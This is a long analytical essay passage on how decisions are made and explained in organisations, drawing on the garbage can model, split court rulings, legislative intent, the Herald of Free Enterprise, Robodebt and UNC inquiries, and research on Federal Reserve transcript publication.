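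*An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2008) explains the fault. All the participants and problems used the same rule to choose where to go, so they tended to move together. The program represented solutions as a single number that reduced everyone's energy, not as separate things. When a flight occurred, all the participants could leave along with all the problems, so the program could record a decision with no participants present.

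Olsen replied that he and his colleagues had chosen this design to express the idea that people in organisations keep meeting the same problems without solving them. But Fioretti and Lomi accepted the criticism, because a model meant to explain that pattern should not have it built in. They wrote a new version in which participants, choices, solutions and problems moved separately and at random. It confirmed five of the eight original findings, including that most decisions solve no problem, that people keep meeting the same problems, and that important choices are the least likely to solve problems. It did not confirm that important problems get solved first.

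This means the theory no longer depends on the programming error, but it supports the theory less than it seems to. Fioretti and Lomi explain that oversight is common in their model because a participant, a choice and a solution are more likely to meet by chance than the same three plus a problem. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that these elements move at random, so the important question is how far people in real organisations behave like that.

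Some evidence comes from *Garbage Can in the Lab* (Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, 2012), in which groups of four people played a smaller version of the original simulation, with eight choices and sixteen problems. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao) reports that the players went to the choice closest to completion 57 per cent of the time, as the model assumes, and to the one furthest from completion 34 per cent of the time. Random moves solved more problems than either the players or the original rule. *On the “yarisugoshi” phenomenon* (Takahashi, 2023) recounts that businesspeople in Japan at first denied that decision by flight took place in their companies, but a questionnaire confirmed that it did.

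The model therefore describes reasonably well something that sometimes happens, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often. Some decisions that look aimless have a hidden motive. Glynn and colleagues give the example of a telephone operator who cuts off a difficult caller, seemingly by accident, to get through more easy calls. If the company rewards operators for the number of calls they handle, an investigator can explain why so many difficult callers get cut off.

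### Judgments without a shared reason

According to the garbage can model, a decision may lack a reason because people were not paying attention. A court's decision can also lack a reason, even when all the judges pay close attention and publish their reasoning.

Levmore's *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* points out that many appeal courts require a majority for the result of a case but not for the reasons. This is practical, since the parties need to know who has won. But a result can stand even though a majority of the judges rejects each argument for it. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the US Supreme Court considered whether Congress could let residents of Washington, DC, sue citizens of the states in federal court, as citizens of different states could already sue each other. Three justices said yes, because of Congress's power over the capital. Two others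 rejected that argument but said yes because they thought the capital counted as a state for this purpose. The remaining four rejected both arguments. The law survived by five votes to four, although the justices had rejected the first argument by six to three and the second by seven to two.

The discursive dilemma concerns how a group could form a consistent view from such votes. Anyone can read the positions of all nine justices, but they do not reveal why the Court upheld the law, because the Court as a body had no reason.

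Lower courts still have to follow such judgments. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court told them to look for the position of the justices who had agreed with the result "on the narrowest grounds". Suppose two judges would let a newspaper publish anything, and three would let it publish anything that is true. All five would support a newspaper that had printed a true story. Protecting true stories is the narrower ground, because judges who would protect everything would also protect true stories. The rule works well when one ground contains the other, as it does here, but it gives no clear answer in a case like *Tidewater*, where neither does.

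When a majority of judges agree on a result but not on the reasons, the disagreement can cause trouble for years. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), five justices agreed to send back rulings against landowners who wanted to fill in wetlands. Four of them thought federal law protected only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. The fifth thought it protected any wetland with a significant connection to navigable waters. Some wetlands pass only one of these tests, and the opinions did not make clear which test the Court had adopted. Lower courts disagreed about which to use until the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2023.

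### Does a legislature have intentions?

Legislators need not give reasons for their votes, yet judges often ask what a legislature intended by an unclear law. In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called legislative intent an oxymoron, arguing that Congress is a "they", not an "it".

Part of Shepsle's argument concerns majority votes that go round in a circle. Suppose three parties of equal size must choose between a road, a railway and neither:

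| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Road | Railway | Neither |
| Party 2 | Railway | Neither | Road |
| Party 3 | Neither | Road | Railway |

Suppose a legislature is choosing between building a road, building a railway and building nothing. A majority prefers the road to the railway, a majority prefers the railway to building nothing, and a majority prefers building nothing to the road. If members vote first between the road and the railway, the road wins but then loses to building nothing. If they vote first between the railway and building nothing, the railway wins but then loses to the road. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result, so it would be misleading to say that the road was chosen because the legislature wanted it most.

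Lupia and McCubbins, in *Lost in Translation*, reply that Shepsle claims too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule that meets certain conditions can avoid this problem for every possible combination of preferences, but he did not prove that the combinations that cause it are common. Lupia and McCubbins add that related theorems about majority voting assume that legislators know everything and have unlimited resources for changing the law. Under more realistic assumptions, one can often infer something about what a majority intended.

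That reply is convincing about cycles, but Shepsle has another argument that does not depend on them. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, imagine two factions that need each other's votes to pass a law on air pollution. One insists on protecting clean air without exception, and the other on allowing some pollution in unspoiled areas. If they cannot compromise, they may put both provisions into the law, knowing that the two will sometimes conflict, and let the courts decide, each gambling that the judges will take its side. They may also agree to leave the question out. A judge who later looks for the factions' intent on the disputed point will find that they meant to leave it unsettled.

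Large bills raise a similar difficulty. Legislators usually vote on the whole package, and rarely on whether to remove one part. If the bill passes, we know that a majority preferred the package to nothing, but a majority may have disliked any particular part of it.

The problem does not arise with every law, since many have an obvious purpose. A speed limit, for example, is meant to make people drive more slowly. But Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, reports that otherwise opposed schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no actual intention on the kind of difficult question that usually reaches a court.

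The problem also affects legislatures more than companies. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) argues that a group can have an intention without adding up its members' views. If a company's staff accept that its chief lawyer decides whether to settle lawsuits, the company intends to settle a case when the lawyer does, even if most of the staff have never heard of it. Members of Congress have not authorized anyone to decide on their behalf what a law means. So there is more likely to be an answer to why a company did something if one office had the authority to decide, although the people in that office may not disclose it.

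Doerfler concludes that judges should pretend a law has a single author and ask what that author would have meant by it. The law professor Bell says judges should consider a legislature's official explanations because the legislature gave them to the public. On this view, the legislature can be held to those explanations whether or not they describe what its members privately wanted.

### Reasons that come after the decision

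Other organisations also give official reasons that poorly describe how they reached a decision. In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March, one of the inventors of the garbage can model, argued that organisations gather much of the information that justifies a decision after they have more or less made it. The history department, for example, might write a statement about the growing importance of medieval trade after agreeing on its candidate.

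The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had suggested in 1977 why organisations do this. An organisation needs outsiders to regard it as competent and proper, so it adopts the plans, departments and procedures they expect. If these do not suit its daily work, it keeps them separate from that work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school might write a detailed teaching policy for its inspectors while its teachers go on teaching as before. Anyone who read the policy to find out why a class was studying fractions would be misled, even if nobody at the school had meant to lie.

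Healy (2010), in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page*, quotes a passage complaining that "realists" cannot make sense of lasting decoupling, where a gap persists between an organization's rules and what it does. Realists assume that rules exist because powerful people want them carried out, so if nobody carries them out, someone must be cheating or not paying attention. The complaint is a fair warning against seeing a plot behind every unused policy. But sometimes people are cheating, and calling the gap normal could give them an excuse.

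Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing conflicting demands can satisfy some of them with what it says, others with what it decides and others with what it does. A city council might announce that it wants less traffic, vote for a network of cycle lanes, and spend its money on widening the ring road. Asking what the council really wants may be a mistake, because environmentalists and motorists both influence it, and each group has got something.

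Brunsson later argued that formal decisions also serve to show who is responsible and to make an action look legitimate. A board may vote to approve a factory that its managers have already started building. The minutes will record a date, names and a reason, but not how the factory began.

An official reason can also conceal the real one. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the stated reason seemed contrived and rejected it without establishing the real one. The question did not appear on the census.

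The history department's statement about medieval trade is different because it does not hide an earlier reason that the department shared. But it could still affect later decisions. Two years later, the new lecturer might quote it when she asks for money to buy copies of medieval account books, and her colleagues might agree because they had said the subject was important. The statement would then correctly explain why they bought the books, even though it was not why they hired her.

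## What did investigators find when they traced decisions in a company, a government and a university?

Official investigators can often read an organisation's private memos and question its staff for weeks, which customers and citizens can rarely do. Their reports are therefore a good test of how much anyone can learn about why an organisation acted as it did. But inquiries usually follow disasters, so they reveal less about ordinary decisions.

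### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The inquiry that year confirmed 188 deaths. A British government page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, now lists 193.

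Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, reconstructed the evening in detail. The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was near the doors but left them open because he did not think closing them was his job. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was supposed to make sure the doors were secure. He thought he saw Stanley coming and went up to the bridge, where the company also expected him to be at sailing time. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from there. The company had ordered captains to assume that a ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody had reported one.

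This explains why the doors were open that night, but not why the company relied on one man being awake. Its managers had received warnings. In October 1983 another of the company's ferries, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, had left Dover with its doors open because its assistant bosun had fallen asleep. In June 1985 a captain of that ship asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. A senior manager circulated the request, and one colleague answered, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Another asked whether the captain needed a light to tell him that the crewman was awake and sober. A captain asked again in October 1986, and the managers again refused. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted the lights to the *Herald*'s sister ships.

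Managers had also turned down a faster ballast pump because the company considered its £25,000 cost too high. The ramp at Zeebrugge was too low for the ship's upper car deck, so the crew pumped water into tanks at the front to lower the bow. They did not have time to pump it all out before sailing, which left the bow lower than usual when the ship picked up speed with its doors open.

Sheen found Lewry, Sabel and Stanley seriously negligent. He suspended Lewry's certificate as a ship's officer for one year and Sabel's for two. He also blamed management at every level up to the board, and wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness". One director had told him that no single director was responsible for safety. Sheen had no power to fine the company, so he ordered it to pay £350,000 towards the cost of the inquiry.

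An inquest jury then decided that the victims had been unlawfully killed. In June 1989 prosecutors brought manslaughter charges against the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people, from Stanley to former senior managers. The trial collapsed in October 1990, after 27 days. The prosecution had to prove an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge said the risk "was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them". He told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Sabel and Stanley.

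Lewry's lawyer said that the company's procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. NASA's managers had similarly been reassured when shuttles returned safely with damaged seals. The *Pride* had sailed with open doors and survived, which may have made the danger look smaller than it was. But two requests for warning lights show that at least some captains had thought about the doors. A manager who read those requests could very likely have foreseen that a ferry might sail with its doors open, although he might not have realised how fast it would capsize.

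The case against the company was also weak because, under English law at the time, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if somebody senior enough to embody it was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not add together the smaller failings of several managers. The Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000) confirmed this after a train crash that killed seven people, and Parliament later created a separate offence for organisations. The old rule favoured large companies, and the first company convicted of manslaughter in England, in 1994, was a one-man business. The more widely a company divided responsibility for safety, the less likely any one director was to have been negligent enough to convict.

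### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them by 26, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose a waitress earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 that year and truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits. Her pay averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so the scheme would count A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. The government would then demand money from her unless she could show otherwise, perhaps by finding payslips from several years earlier.

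Wilson and Brown report in *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* that the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people and that the scheme was linked to several suicides. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when the benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had already agreed to pay in instalments. The government later settled a class action in a deal worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

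Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services designed and ran it, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and the law behind it. Lawyers warned one department or the other several times that averaging might be unlawful, but the warnings often failed to reach the people who needed them:

| Date | Legal advice | Who had it | Who did not |
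|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Averaging may not be consistent with the law | Social Services | The cabinet committee that approved the scheme in 2015 |
| August 2018 | Averaging is not a lawful basis for a debt | Social Services | Human Services |
| September 2019 | The government has no proper legal basis for debts that rest only on averaging | Human Services | Social Services, for six weeks |

The 2018 advice came from a private law firm, Clayton Utz. Social Services did not pass it on to Human Services. Lawyers Weekly quotes the official inquiry's view that Human Services would otherwise probably have needed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, sooner. When it consulted him a year later, his advice ended the scheme.

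The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel witnesses to give evidence, traced the problem back to early 2015 in its *Report* (2023). That February, Human Services sent its proposal to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister. The covering document indicated that averaging would require a change in the law. Morrison authorised the officials to develop the idea. On 25 March a cabinet committee approved a version that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

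The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have discovered this in 2017. Social Services officials met his staff in January but did not mention the 2014 advice. In February they sent it to him with new advice that defended the scheme. They falsely said that the old advice concerned a different proposal, and they left out the lawyers' instructions, which would have shown otherwise. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission criticised him for not seriously considering independent legal advice. His investigation shows that outside scrutiny can do harm, because his report helped to keep an unlawful scheme going for another two and a half years.

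The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it recommended that other authorities consider action against individuals. The New Daily (2023) listed four bodies that received referrals: the public service regulator, the federal police, the president of a law society and the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2024 the public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Most had already left the service, which limited the sanctions the regulator could impose.

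The National Anti-Corruption Commission first decided to do nothing about the six people referred to it. An official inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, so the commission appointed a retired judge to reconsider the decision. Investigators then questioned the six people and 33 other witnesses in private. The commission's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

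Neither will be prosecuted based on these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. De Somerville told Wilson and Brown she was disappointed but not surprised.

The other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had not acted corruptly, according to the same report. The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. He had said that officials told him averaging was an established practice, and the Royal Commission rejected this as untrue. The later investigation heard evidence that staff had long used averaging as a last resort, after an officer had tried and failed to get better information from employers and others. Robodebt used averaging without that search. Two of the officials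 who designed it sincerely believed that this made no difference in principle, so they saw no need to change the law.

The later investigation also described how little attention ministers could give the proposal. It was one of 51 from Morrison's portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Ministers relied on summaries from the finance department and seldom studied the attached documents. The scheme was expected to save about A$1 billion through more than 860,000 checks, which was achievable only if it averaged people's earnings automatically. Other departments must have understood that, but none objected to how the proposal described the scheme.

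In the three weeks before the committee met, some of the officials who had first thought the law had to change came to think it did not. This change of mind mattered a great deal, but it involved no formal decision. The Royal Commission thought that officials had been trying to satisfy Morrison's wish to avoid new legislation, but every official who gave evidence to the later investigation said that Morrison had never expressed that wish to them. Malisa Golightly, a senior official who had pressed her staff hard to deliver the scheme, died before either inquiry could question her.

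The later investigation's account of cabinet business seems realistic, even though ministers can benefit from not reading the attachments and Morrison has an obvious interest in blaming his department. It is also worrying, because it means that ministers can approve a billion-dollar scheme in good faith without anyone in cabinet understanding how it works.

### Classes without teaching at North Carolina

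The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill offered hundreds of irregular classes between 1993 and 2011 that had no lectures and no professor. Students handed in one paper at the end of term. Deborah Crowder, who was the administrator of the African and Afro-American studies department and not a member of the faculty, usually gave it a high grade.

More than 3,100 students took these classes. The Daily Tar Heel (2014), the student newspaper, reported that their average grade was 3.62 out of 4, compared with 2.84 in the department's ordinary classes. The extra marks raised 329 students' averages above 2.0, including 81 who would otherwise have missed the average they needed to graduate. Athletes made up 47.4 per cent of enrolments in the classes by the time Crowder retired in 2009, but about 4 per cent of undergraduates. Most of the students probably did nothing dishonest under the rules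 as they understood them, but they paid for teaching they did not get.

The university took two attempts to find out what had happened. *Academic Anomalies Review* (Martin, 2012) concluded that the problem was academic and confined to one department, not a scheme by the athletics staff. Martin, a former governor of the state, had no power to make anyone talk, and neither Crowder nor the head of her department, Julius Nyang'oro, spoke to him.

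They did speak to the next investigator, Kenneth Wainstein, a former federal prosecutor. By then Nyang'oro was facing a criminal charge over being paid for a summer course he had not taught. The local prosecutor dropped the charge in return for his cooperation, and did not charge Crowder. *Investigation of Irregular Classes in the Department of African and Afro-American Studies* (Wainstein, Jay and Kukowski, 2014) therefore explains how the classes began. Crowder started them because she sympathized with struggling students, including athletes. Nyang'oro largely left her to run the department, and after she retired he offered several more such classes himself.

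Academic counsellors in the athletics department knew enough about the classes to take advantage of them, and steered athletes towards them for 18 years, according to WRAL's *UNC advisors steered athletes to sham classes; 9 disciplined* (2014). When Crowder was leaving, counsellors told the football coaches in a slide that players had been taking classes that did not require them to attend, take notes or stay awake, and that these classes no longer existed. Wainstein's report did not directly implicate coaches or senior athletics officials in the scheme, as ESPN's *UNC report* (2014) noted, but after that presentation the coaches must have suspected that something was wrong.

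Other people at the university knew part of what was happening. Bobbi Owen, a senior dean, noticed that Nyang'oro was supervising far too many independent studies and asked him to cut back. The Daily Tar Heel reported that Owen apparently did not tell anyone more senior. Jan Boxill taught sports ethics, counselled the women's basketball team and later chaired the faculty. Investigators found emails in which she and Crowder discussed what grades to give players. UNC-Chapel Hill acknowledges in its own summary that various staff saw warning signs and did not ask questions.

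The university disciplined nine employees, and in 2015 its accreditor placed it on probation for a year. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which regulates college sport in the United States, could have imposed much heavier penalties, such as fines and the loss of championships. In October 2017 it decided it could not find the university guilty of academic misconduct. The classes had been open to all students, so the NCAA's panel could not show that the university had created them solely to benefit athletes. NCAA rules also left each university to judge whether its courses were fraudulent, and the university said the classes had not broken its own rules at the time.

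The panel found only that Nyang'oro and Crowder had failed to cooperate with the NCAA's investigation. It restricted Nyang'oro's employment in college sport for five years, which probably had little effect on him because he was a retired professor of African studies. It did not penalise Crowder, who had eventually given an interview.

The NCAA's decision depended on what the university was willing to call the classes. Nobody seriously disputed that they had involved no teaching, so more facts could not settle the matter. The university had told its accreditor that the conduct was academic fraud, then told the NCAA that this description was a mistake. A person who changed their story this way would lose credibility, and the NCAA panel was openly sceptical, but under its rules it could not overrule the university's judgment of its own courses.

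### Was the answer hidden, scattered or missing?

At North Carolina, Crowder knew why the classes existed and how she graded them, and investigators learned a great deal once she agreed to talk. The earlier review failed more because it lacked leverage than because university decisions are inherently hard to explain. It is still unclear why so many people who suspected something did nothing, and each may have had a different reason.

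In the Robodebt case, the information was mainly scattered, though officials also hid some of it. Lawyers had identified the central problem before the scheme began, but their advice stayed in one department while another ran the scheme and a committee of busy ministers approved it. Anyone who had compared the 2014 advice with the cabinet proposal would have seen that something was missing. Separately, Wilson misled the Ombudsman, and investigators could trace that failure to a specific person, date and false statement.

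Of the three cases, the ferry company's is the hardest to trace to a decision. Investigators knew where everyone was that night and which managers had refused the warning lights, but probably no one ever decided that captains should go to sea without knowing whether the doors were shut. The practice grew out of standing orders, tight timetables and a history of safe voyages, and no director was responsible for questioning it. Sheen could blame the managers for failing to make a decision, but he had no reasons for one to report.

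All three organisations were less opaque than Railton's description of organisations might suggest. Investigators named three members of the ferry's crew, two Australian officials and two university employees, and explained fairly precisely what each had done wrong. These people's actions do not account for all the harm, and most of those named in the ferry and university cases were close to the daily work. Even so, an organisation that says nobody was responsible may not have looked very hard.

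Getting the answers involved legal concessions and a long delay. North Carolina's prosecutor gave up a criminal case to get Nyang'oro's account, and the Australian investigators obtained admissions that no criminal court could use. The corruption findings came eleven years after the cabinet committee approved Robodebt, by which time both officials concerned had retired.

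## How much do records, disclosure rules and open meetings reveal?

Customers, voters and journalists lack the powers of an official inquiry, so they usually depend on routine tools such as freedom of information requests, minutes and audits. These tools are better for finding out what an organisation did, and sometimes what resulted, than why it acted. If a hospital closes its maternity ward, everyone can see the closure, and researchers can later count the babies born in ambulances. The reason for the closure might be recorded in a memo or known only to the managers, or the managers might not have shared a single reason.

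A freedom of information law lets people ask a public body for documents it already holds. It does not make officials explain anything they never wrote down, and it rarely covers private companies. Officials can also black out parts of what they release. After a British court ordered the House of Commons to disclose some members' expenses in 2008, the Commons prepared to publish everyone's claims without their addresses. In May 2009 the Daily Telegraph obtained an uncensored copy. Without the addresses in it, nobody could have worked out that some members had changed which house they called their second home so that they could claim for both.

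Minutes record what a meeting decided and usually summarise the arguments, often without naming the speakers. Open meetings let the public hear the arguments, but members can settle matters beforehand. In the United States, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires many federal agencies run by boards to meet in public. Some board members responded by sending their assistants to negotiate and then voting in writing.

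An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, and depends heavily on what managers say about its contracts. KPMG approved Carillion's accounts in March 2017, less than a year before the company collapsed. In July 2017 Carillion announced that its contracts were worth £845 million less than it had said.

Lawsuits can reveal more about private companies, because a court can order them to hand over internal papers. Litigation in the 1990s brought out millions of pages from American tobacco companies, including a 1969 memo that said "Doubt is our product". The memo states the company's reasons very clearly, but it took decades to come out. Companies can also withhold their lawyers' advice, and many cases settle before the other side has seen much.

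A whistleblower can describe things that nobody recorded and explain what the records mean. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, became worried around 1990 about how many babies were dying after heart surgery there, and began collecting figures. A public inquiry later concluded that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died there than would have died at a typical unit. Whistleblowing depends on somebody who knows enough and is willing to risk their career, as Bolsin did before eventually moving to Australia.

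### When watching makes decisions worse

People who have to control an organisation do not always gain from knowing more about it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that if experts care about looking competent, watching what they do can make them ignore their own evidence.

In a version of Prat's example, a fund manager must put an investor's money into one of two private companies, a drug firm or a shipping firm. Only one will succeed, and each is equally likely to do so. Half of all managers are skilled, but nobody, including the managers, knows which half. A skilled manager's research is always right when the drug firm is going to succeed, but no better than a coin toss when the shipping firm is. An unskilled manager's research is no better than a coin toss in either case.

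Suppose the investor sees only whether the fund made a profit. A profit raises the chance that the manager is skilled from one-half to three-fifths, and a loss lowers it to one-third. A manager who wants to look skilled should therefore try to make a profit by following the research, which gives the right answer five times in eight.

Now suppose the investor also sees which company the manager chose, and expects managers to follow their research. The chance that the manager is skilled then becomes:

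| | Drug firm succeeds | Shipping firm succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Manager chose the drug firm | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager chose the shipping firm | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing the drug firm never looks worse than choosing the shipping firm, and it may look much better. So a manager whose research favours the shipping firm will choose the drug firm anyway. Once every manager does this, they are right only half the time. The investor learns nothing about their skill from their choices, and would have done better to promise not to look at them.

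Revealing choices does harm only when one choice is much stronger evidence of skill than the other. Otherwise managers still follow their research, and an investor who sees their choices can judge them better. Good information about results also makes it safer to reveal choices, because a loss is then more likely to expose a manager who ignored the research. Prat therefore thinks it makes sense to keep a decision's working papers secret until people can begin to judge its effects. He notes that more than thirty countries had open government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Waiting is harder to accept for something like a health reform, whose effects may take years to appear.

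The model also leaves out much of the misconduct people want openness to prevent, because its manager can't steal the money or skip the research. It gives good reason to be careful about watching honest experts who worry about their careers, but little reason to let an organisation keep its accounts secret.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

An accident at the US Federal Reserve made it possible to test how people behave when they know others will read their words. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members when full: seven governors and the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Twelve members vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did reuse the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts.

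Most members of the Fed's policy committee learned in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, that 17 years of meeting transcripts existed. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* describes the discovery as a surprise even to many of the Fed's top officials. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

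The transcripts contain more than the votes, which the Fed had always published. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. Her corrected figures show that voting members spoke against Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8 per cent of the time and non-voting members 19.3 per cent of the time, while only 7.5 per cent of the official votes were dissents. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) similarly describes wide disagreement within a publicly united committee, and reports that final decisions follow the chair's preference far more closely than any other member's.

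Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the same period, which covered 72 meetings, to see whether publication changed how often members disagreed with Greenspan aloud. After allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own forecasts, they found that members were less likely to challenge him after 1993, but voting did not change. If members had simply come to agree with Greenspan, dissenting votes would probably have fallen too, although they were already so rare that a small fall would have been hard to detect. They also found that members became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

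Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, asked whether publication also made members work harder. They used software that sorts words into topics, and separated the two main parts of each meeting. In the first part, members describe the state of the economy, usually from prepared notes. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond. The average contribution of the 19 people who were members in late 1993 changed as follows:

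| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% | −16% |
| Questions | −2.5% | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

The small falls in statements and questions in the economic discussion could easily be due to chance. In the policy discussion, members clearly made longer speeches and talked to one another less.

These averages don't prove that publication was the cause. The economy was changing too, and after 1993 the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Publication should affect newcomers more because they still have to build a reputation, whereas editing and the state of the economy should affect everyone about equally.

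They found signs of both more preparation and more conformity. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years' experience at the Fed, newcomers increased their use of numbers in the economic discussion by an extra 48 per cent of the earlier average and raised a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they cut their statements by an extra 34 per cent and their questions by an extra 52 per cent, and kept to fewer topics. Their estimated probability of voicing no dissent rose by an extra 3.5 per cent.

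The evidence of preparation is stronger than the evidence that newcomers suppressed their disagreement. The 3.5 per cent figure comes from software that predicted dissent from the topics members talked about. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of disagreement instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant.

Even a nearly complete transcript misses what people said before the meeting. Greenspan used to visit the governors one at a time in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably do not explain the results, which became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out. But a historian may not be able to tell from the transcript why a governor supported a rate rise, because the persuasion may have happened during an unrecorded visit.

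### Did the Fed's decisions get worse?

Less open disagreement does harm only if it leads to worse decisions, and the evidence on that is more favourable to publication. Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by checking whether others later spoke about the topics they raised. Newcomers' influence grew after 1993, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that their extra preparation outweighed their loss of frankness. However, a newcomer who stuck to subjects that Greenspan was likely to raise again anyway would also score well on this measure.

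The LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) reports that the share of sentences containing words associated with reasoning rose from 14.3 per cent before the Fed became more transparent to 18.6 per cent afterwards. Transparency can't explain the whole increase, because the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987, six years before anyone knew about the meeting transcripts.

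The most ambitious attempt to answer the question is *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), which examines 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It finds that disagreement with the chair fell after 1993, by about ten percentage points among governors, who had previously disagreed 29 per cent of the time. It also models members as differing in how good their information is, how much they care about their reputations, and whether they fear inflation or recession more.

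In the model, members give the right recommendation more often overall when the public can read what they said. Members who habitually favour high or low interest rates hide this leaning to look competent and unbiased, so they follow the evidence more closely. This gain outweighs the harm from conformity. Openness works better in recessions and secrecy in booms, so someone worried mainly about inflation might still prefer secret meetings.

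The result depends on the model, because nobody can directly observe which recommendations were right. Iaryczower and colleagues infer this from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, and they treat each decision as a choice between a higher and a lower rate. Their work still weakens the case against publication, because it shows how a committee could disagree less and decide better. It also suggests that members think about more than one audience, because after 1993 the regional presidents' recommendations responded more to unemployment in their own districts.

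The Bank of England has tried to encourage preparation without encouraging conformity. Its rate-setters came to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and keeping the first day private.

### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

Plenty of economists outside the Fed can follow the arguments about interest rates in its transcripts, but many other experts have to answer to people who know much less than they do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that demands for openness can make these experts less honest. If they know that the public will see everything they write, they "may massage the truth", and a head teacher may write a reference too bland to be useful.

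Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that openness can damage experts' decisions even when the experts never lie. Their real reasons are often hard for non-experts to understand, so experts who must justify everything to the public will be drawn towards choices that are easy to justify. Suppose an arts council's staff can tell that a small theatre is doing original work, but they have to defend every grant to taxpayers. Because ticket sales are easier to explain than originality, the staff stop using the judgment they were hired for and give the money to a theatre that is already full, for reasons they can truthfully publish.

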